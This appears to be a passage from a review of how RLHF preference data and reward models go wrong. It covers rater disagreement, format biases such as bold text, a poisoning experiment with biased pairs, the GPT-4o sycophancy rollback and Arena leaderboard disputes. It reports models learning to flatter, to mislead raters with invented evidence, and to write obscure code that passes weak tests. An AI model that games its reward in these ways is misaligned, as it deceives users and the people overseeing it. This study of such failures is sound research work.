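*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two large sets of comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

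Weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both are far below the conventional standard of 0.8. But the share of divergent pairs can be misleading, because it rises with the number of raters. If four raters each independently chose the less popular answer 12% of the time, and there were no ties, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter.

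To find out why raters disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and marked the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

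In 20% of MultiPref's divergent pairs, both responses refused the request but in different ways. Most of the other causes of disagreement are matters on which careful people can differ. Someone who asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift may want a few lines or a page of considerations. When a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer may describe the server and another may display a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

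The study provides better evidence of what raters could have disagreed about than of why they did. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. The answers don't show whether a rater clicked carelessly, so the researchers would usually have attributed a disagreement caused by carelessness to length, format or some other visible difference. They also read only pairs on which raters disagreed. Many pairs on which raters agreed probably also had one long answer and one short one, and without knowing how many, it is hard to tell whether length makes disagreement more likely.

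Even so, the results suggest that not every minority vote is an error. They also complicate the idea that raters simply prefer longer answers, since a dataset may favour length on average while individual raters disagree about it. Standard reward models also tended to predict a clear winner where raters were divided. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they diverged.

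Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27.3%. The remaining variation could come from values the survey did not measure, unsettled opinions or carelessness.

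### What a flagged rating means

Software can also estimate how many ratings in a dataset are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that 38.97% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, is potentially noisy. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability.

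In its basic form, the method starts with a classifier that predicts the labels of examples it did not see in training. For each label, the tool averages the probability the classifier gives that label across the examples that have it, and uses this average as a threshold. Suppose that answers marked "chosen" receive an average probability of 0.6 of being chosen. If an answer marked "rejected" receives a 0.7 probability of being chosen, the tool flags it. Pan and colleagues divide the number of flagged examples, 125,334, by the total, 321,600. They give few details about the classifier or how they prepared HH-RLHF.

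A flag therefore shows that the classifier and the rating disagree, and the classifier may be wrong. Human choices in HH-RLHF are hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on them, and none reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding information about length, refusals, toxicity and relevance to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84. Some ratings that had looked unpredictable evidently followed a pattern the earlier models had missed.

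Comparisons cause a further problem because the method of Pan and colleagues scores single answers. Each answer in HH-RLHF presumably counted as a separate example marked "chosen" or "rejected". If a rater correctly picks the slightly better of two good answers, a classifier that scores them separately may predict "chosen" for both, and the tool would then flag the rejected one. If every pair contained two answers of similar quality, the tool could flag about half of the dataset even if the raters made no mistakes.

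The other estimates fit this explanation. In SHP, another dataset of human comparisons, the tool flagged 47.8% of examples. In three datasets that provide scores or severity levels for individual answers, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%. The difference may be due as much to the format of the data as to how careful the raters were. HH-RLHF also mixes two sets of instructions, so a rater can correctly choose the less harmful answer when a classifier predicts the more helpful one.

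The method can also miss real mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers, a classifier trained on their choices will not flag a vote for a confident wrong answer, and it may flag the rating of someone who checked the facts.

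## What models trained on flawed ratings learn

Researchers cannot tell from recorded votes whether a reward model has learned to reward bold text for its own sake, because the answers with bold text may also have been better. They can test this by giving the reward model two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. They can also deliberately add biased comparisons to the training data, or train a policy and check whether its answers improve or only look better.

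### Bold text, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks or an affirmative tone, such as an opening "Sure". GPT-4, which developers often use as a judge in place of people, showed the same preferences, usually more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

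The researchers made 200 pairs of answers for each feature by taking an answer that contained it and removing only that feature. A reward model unaffected by the feature would prefer the original about half the time. The table shows how often three public reward models and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original.

| Feature | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 98.0% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
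| Lists | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 15.0% | 55.0% | 28.0% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 80.5% |
| Links | 64.5% | 27.0% | 62.0% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 88.8% |

All three reward models strongly preferred bold text, but their other preferences mostly differed. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, showed no preference on lists but scored the bold version higher 98% of the time. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove other biases, and that training strengthened its preference for lists.

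Some of these preferences may be sound, since numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow. A preference for bold text is harder to defend. In one of the paper's examples, both answers consist of the words "Arts & Culture", and the only difference is that the winning answer is in bold. But nobody asked people to judge the edited pairs, so the percentages do not show how far the reward models' preferences differ from those of raters.

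### How few biased comparisons are enough

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a bias. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers, and deleted the examples that contained bold text or lists. They added a small number of pairs in which the same answer appeared with and without bold text or a list, and always marked the formatted version as better.

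| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 comparisons and 0.70% at most about 500.

So few comparisons could have such an effect because the rest of the data contained no evidence about lists. Almost any score for lists would have fitted that data equally well, so the added pairs determined the score. The responses in each added pair also differed only in whether they used a list, so nothing else could explain the preference. In ordinary ratings, responses with lists also differ in content, and some raters dislike lists, so 100 biased comparisons would probably matter less.

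However, ordinary data can contain many more than 100 comparisons biased in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without adding or deleting anything for format, it preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. This bias came from GPT-4's own scores and was stronger than the bias produced by the deliberate attack.

### From the reward model to the policy

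Best-of-N exploited the injected bias only moderately. With a reward model that had learned to favour bold text and lists, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Further training had a larger effect. The researchers started with a language model that hardly ever used bold text and trained it in three ways. In the first, the model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on those pairs. The second repeated this process for three rounds, using answers from the updated language model each time. The third used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

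| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The one-round and three-round versions used the same number of prompts, so the extra bold text did not come from extra data. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues suggests a reason. Selection can only slightly increase bold text when it appears in 0.4% of answers, but once the first round has made it more common, the reward model has more bold answers to select from in the next round.

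The figures do not show how much of the rise came from the injected pairs. Other teams had trained two policies from the same starting model with reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. Even so, one policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, and the other used lists in 57.4%.

After three rounds of DPO, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Its score on a set of hard mathematics problems went from 30.0% to 30.7%, and its score on a programming test from 63.4% to 62.8%. Since GPT-4 also prefers bold text and lists, format may account for part of the gain on AlpacaEval. But the training prompts were general requests, and a policy can become more useful for those without getting better at mathematics.

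### Comparing reward models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge the same pairs of rewritten answers. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in both. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain version says that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

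Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers measured how often four reward models preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often a model's choice conflicted with the majority of raters. The conflict rate averaged 39.4% but varied widely between features.

Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with raters on only about 15% of those pairs because people liked structure too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with raters on more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

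The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. This is compatible with the tilt toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues found on 30–40% of prompts. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when used as judges, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore make flattery worse.

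The reward models and raters chose flattery at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. This figure may be somewhat too high because raters could declare a tie, and the measure counts any pair without a majority for the altered answer as a vote for the plain one. On such a pair, a reward model that scored the altered answer even slightly higher would be marked wrong.

### Where the preferences came from

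All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of only 0.18. A bonus that small decides the result every time when two answers differ only in jargon, but larger differences in quality would usually outweigh it when a reward model compares two ordinary answers. The edited pairs therefore show the direction of a reward model's bias better than its size.

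Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the edited pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. The link to raters is less certain. The paper describes the Skywork labels as human preferences, but the collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to correct biases in automated judges. The researchers also did not test the effect of the imbalance directly by retraining a reward model on data without it.

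To correct this, they added comparisons in which the answer with the feature was rejected. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original winner as the better answer. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, the average conflict with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

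The conflict rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Such increases are a predictable risk of the method, because in every new pair the feature appears only in the losing answer. This teaches the reward model to penalise lists even where people find them useful. Before the treatment, the reward models favoured structure about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so penalising these features moved the models further from the raters' preferences.

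### Intended and unintended lessons

Edited pairs test one feature at a time, whereas *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of many features at once in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It compared two small public reward models from OpenAssistant. One was trained on three other datasets, including the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and the other was trained on those three plus HH-RLHF.

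GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment and refusal. Revel and colleagues then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the other features stayed the same.

Before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, it scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The extra points it gave for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on these ratings therefore taught the reward model much of what Anthropic wanted but did not remove its preference for eloquence. In a further test, rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choice.

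The second reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of pairs in its own training data, giving the higher score to the answer they had rejected. The first reward model disagreed on 43%. On 8% of pairs, the first model agreed with the raters and the second did not, so training on the ratings had reversed a correct prediction.

Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the ratings. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models predicted correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The raters may have made mistakes on the second group, or GPT-4 and the reward models may share a preference that the raters lack, much as GPT-4 and FsfairX both favour links although people do not. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the disputed pairs.

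### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. In 2024, Wen, Lou and colleagues found that this accuracy only imperfectly predicts the quality of the trained policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, two more recent papers described above, also question whether accuracy is a good guide. Biases like those Zhang and colleagues measured offer one explanation, because accuracy counts every mistake equally even though some mistakes affect the trained policy more than others.

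Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are right, and one in ten of the wrong answers has a bold heading. One reward model ranks the wrong answers with bold headings highest, then all the right answers, then the other wrong answers. On pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is 90% accurate. Another reward model isn't swayed by bold headings, but it fails to recognise a fifth of the right answers and ranks them below all the wrong ones, so it is 80% accurate.

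Best-of-16 with the first model picks a wrong answer whenever any of the 16 is wrong and has a bold heading, which happens 56% of the time. With the second model, it picks a wrong answer only when the model identifies no right answer among the 16, which happens about three times in 10,000. The second model is far better for this purpose despite being less accurate, because optimisation selects answers that a reward model overrates and passes over those it underrates.

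Accuracy tests can also miss a bias because they contain few pairs that would reveal it. In each of RewardBench's four categories, fewer than 1.5% of pairs have bold text in only one of the two answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of their UltraFeedback reward model that learned separate scores for quality and format. From the first version to the second, the preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. On the RewardBench pairs that did not differ in format, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy in three categories, and the second was 4.6 percentage points better in the fourth, reasoning. These scores alone would not have shown a developer that the first version strongly favoured bold text.

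### Training policies that convince raters

A policy's overuse of bold headings is annoying but easy to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) (a different team from Wen, Lou and colleagues) asked whether RLHF can also make wrong answers harder for people to recognise.

In the first task, the policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from general Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, the policy wrote programs. There was not enough rating data to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of its tests. They chose this stand-in because raters in a pilot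 study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the policy before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes for each passage question, with the passage on the screen, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

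RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved them more often. The table's last column covers questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
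| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on passages before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540). Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

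The raters' explanations suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant text. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented evidence that looked relevant. One argument about academic publishing included made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read and were more likely to pass the raters' tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test a rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made its mistake easy to find.

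The 3-minute limit matters to these results because reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so raters could only skim. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of the passage questions, and guessing would have made them wrong on 50%. They therefore had little ability to judge correctness that the training could weaken.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the passage task. During training, both reward models scored answers using only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the story's absence.

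The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to identify the right answer, it judged that about 86–88% did not. In their reproduction of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy that can't find the answer can still raise its reward by arguing more convincingly for a guess.

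They then reran one of the three settings, the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose during training, from 49% to 72% according to the main text, or from 36% to 70% according to an appendix. Either way, the policy learned to answer correctly when it had the information to do so.

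A further run kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full stories had contributed to it. The critics define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises. That did not happen in this run, so the change of model or prompt must also have made a difference. But their definition is narrow, because a policy could become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat. Even in the original experiment, accuracy fell only from about 52% to about 50%.

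A policy can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more persuasive. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers more often than those of the model it started from.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real raters do not have time to check a long document against every answer, so a reward model without the story represents them realistically. They also consider shortened inputs normal in such training.

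The first part of this reply is partly convincing. A rater who skims is like the raters in Lang and colleagues' theory, who see only part of what happened. But skimming three minutes' worth of a story is different from never seeing it. The raters in the study could look up a quotation, while the reward model had no way to detect an invented one. A shortage of raters' time also doesn't explain why the policy would be unable to read the story, and a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would normally fix them.

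The programming results are less exposed to this criticism. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not rerun this training. The reward came from real tests, but there were too few of them, so it resembled a rater who tries two easy cases and approves whatever passes. The experiment shows what happens when a model is optimised against a weak check, but it did not test what a reward model trained on programmers' ratings would learn.

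The measurements of human raters also remain valid. Under the same time limits, raters accepted more wrong outputs from the models after training than before, in all three settings. In a smaller follow-up, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted increased much less than under the flawed rewards. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that training can make errors more persuasive when the reward cannot distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF meets that condition, because a company's reward model normally receives the whole prompt but is trained on the judgments of raters who may not have checked the facts.

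## User votes and paid rating in deployed systems

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. On Arena, a public website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors compare two chatbots and vote for the better one. Companies also pay people to rate answers. Evidence from these three settings is closer to real use than evidence from an experiment, but it is weaker on causes because developers change many things at once and outsiders rarely see the ratings.

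### Judging answers to one's own questions

Users mostly rate answers to their own questions, which gives them some advantages over paid raters, who have to guess what a stranger wanted. A user knows whether a short answer would have been enough, and may find out later whether a suggested recipe worked.

Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of the response, and they may believe a false premise in their own question. Suppose someone who thinks that antibiotics cure colds asks how to persuade a doctor to prescribe some. A chatbot that drafts a persuasive request may get a thumbs-up, while one that explains why antibiotics won't help may not. A paid rater can share the misconception, but isn't sick and has no stake in being right. Employers can also tell paid raters to look things up and test them with gold questions, which is hard to do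 with the public.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote also carries less information than a comparison, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. A user who receives a flattering answer, for example, never sees a frank one to compare it with. The votes come only from users who choose to give them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

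OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the sycophancy mainly to user ratings. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the model's behavior, and had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more complicated account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that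 user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is 0.4 points lower. At 70%, its total is still 0.1 points lower, so a test of that change alone finds nothing wrong. A second change of the same size, to 60%, puts its total 0.2 points higher, and training then begins to amplify flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

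OpenAI changed several things in the same update, so its diagnosis can't isolate one cause. It calls its account an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The case is good evidence that a deployed model became more sycophantic after an update that gave user ratings more influence, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main reason.

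### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users who tried the new version. Part of the training reward also came from user feedback, so if users' thumbs ratings favoured agreeable answers, the test was likely to count the resulting sycophancy as an improvement. Reidsma and Carletta's simulations showed the same weakness.

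OpenAI's own testers, who try each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks", came closer to noticing the problem. Some reported that this model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it, and research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. OpenAI had to choose between relying on the positive metrics and acting on a few testers' unease, and it released the model.

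Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help where users tire of flattery or see the consequences of bad advice, but a user who never discovers the mistake can remain satisfied for years.

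### Separating style from strength on Arena

Arena uses votes for a different purpose, which is to rank chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site reveals the two chatbots' names only after the user has voted. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot instead of each answer. It ranks the chatbots by score on a public leaderboard, which companies quote when they launch a model.

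In August 2024 three of the site's researchers tried to estimate how much of a chatbot's score came from presentation. Their method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, is called style control. It adds style to the regression as if it were another competitor:

P(left wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_left − β_right + γ · z)))

Here each β is a chatbot's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The researchers measured style by length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of about 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but about 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

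Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are usually twice as long. If the length coefficient γ were 0.9, length would account for 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 of the gap. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53% at equal length.

The regression can make this division because a chatbot's answers vary in length from one question to the next. It attributes wins to length if a chatbot wins more often when its answer is the longer one, and to the chatbot itself if it wins just as often with the shorter answer. If there were only two chatbots and one always wrote exactly twice as much as the other, any division of the credit would fit the votes equally well.

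Rankings moved noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models whose high positions had puzzled people, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect, followed by formatting. Formatting's second place is compatible with the strong preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues found in reward models, because the responses in each of their pairs differed only in bolding.

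### What style control cannot remove

Style control may remove real differences in quality along with the effect of style. Worked steps make a mathematical answer both longer and better, and the regression attributes part of the benefit of the reasoning to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang raise this example and say that randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of length properly. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how the chatbots would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted, and doesn't show which chatbot is more accurate.

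The adjustment can also subtract too little, because it corrects only for the features it measures. A confident wrong answer of ordinary length gets full credit for its votes, as does a wrong answer that agrees with the voter's mistaken belief.

In April 2025 Arena tested adding two factors to its adjustment, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

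A 64% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, but cheerfulness may not account for all of it. Recent models seem more expressive than older ones, according to the same post, and they are often better in other ways. A positive tone still helped in the regression, which is more informative than the raw win rates because it accounts for each chatbot's overall strength. Arena also reports that the effect stayed strong without the formatting measures, but that check adds little because the estimated effect of tone could then include the effect of any formatting that tends to accompany it.

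Arena's voters did not generally favour a neutral tone, then, though tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is balanced.

### The dispute over Llama 4

The most public argument about optimising for these votes began the same month, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the Arena result of one of them, Maverick. The entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

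LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and the results of their conversations for inspection. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The entry's name included the word "experimental", and the rules did not expressly forbid customised entries, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Voters did like the entry, but readers mistakenly took its rank as information about a model they could download.

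Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental Maverick entry's success. The Decoder reports that it fell from second place to fifth when style control was switched on. The ordinary version did far worse when LMArena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* says it ranked below the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. If that figure is right, most of the difference between the two versions came from something the four style measures did not capture. Tone and emojis are plausible explanations, and the experimental entry dropped when Arena adjusted for them. The two versions may also have differed in substance, and the phrase "optimised for chat" does not specify whether Meta used a reward model trained on votes, different instructions or some other method.

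Arena then tightened its policy. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company with an early-access model to confirm in writing that the leaderboard version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. A score from anonymous testing stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

Companies may still test several private variants before choosing one to release. Critics argue that this inflates scores, because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Arena answers that the boost is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. The effect seems minor, since 11 points correspond to a win rate of 51.6% between otherwise equal chatbots.

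However, new votes would not remove a real difference in appeal. A company that tries 20 variants and releases the most popular is applying best-of-N to whole chatbots, with voters in place of the reward model. If voters like cheerful answers, the selection will favour a cheerful variant, which will also do well in later votes.

### Arena's method in 2026

LMArena still uses style control, and says that the package it has released as open source produces all its leaderboards, including the style-controlled ones. But in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A style weight estimated on general conversation may therefore be wrong for a particular kind of question.

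Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. This filter can reduce random error, but voters who consistently prefer the longer answer would look normal if most people share that preference.

In 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured a chatbot from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. The preference for the left is a systematic error, since position has nothing to do with quality, though it need not favour any one chatbot if the site varies which side each appears on. The preference for the same company may reflect a reasonable wish for continuity. Arena corrected for both as it does for length, by adding a term to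 the regression.

In June 2026 it also introduced a leaderboard for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The leaderboard uses signs such as whether users download the resulting file or have to repeat a request. These signs are less direct than a vote but may be harder to influence with a pleasant tone.

Votes on Arena can affect chatbots as well as rank them. Arena shares conversation data from private tests with the companies whose models were tested, so that they can improve those models. Outsiders usually can't tell how a company then uses the data. Researchers have also trained reward models on public Arena votes, including one that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used in their experiments.

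### Paid rating work

Much less is publicly known about the people companies pay to rate answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise earlier research and journalism about them. Large AI companies often hire raters through vendors, which reportedly charge much more than they pay the workers. Some platforms have tens of thousands of workers. Reports describe low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, limited mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed.

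Most of this evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, in which workers read violent or abusive material and decide whether it breaks a rule. Less of it covers people who compare chatbot answers. The same vendors may employ both groups, but public sources rarely show how much the groups overlap, how tasks are assigned or what a rater has read earlier that day. These sources describe working conditions but do not measure their effect on any particular model.

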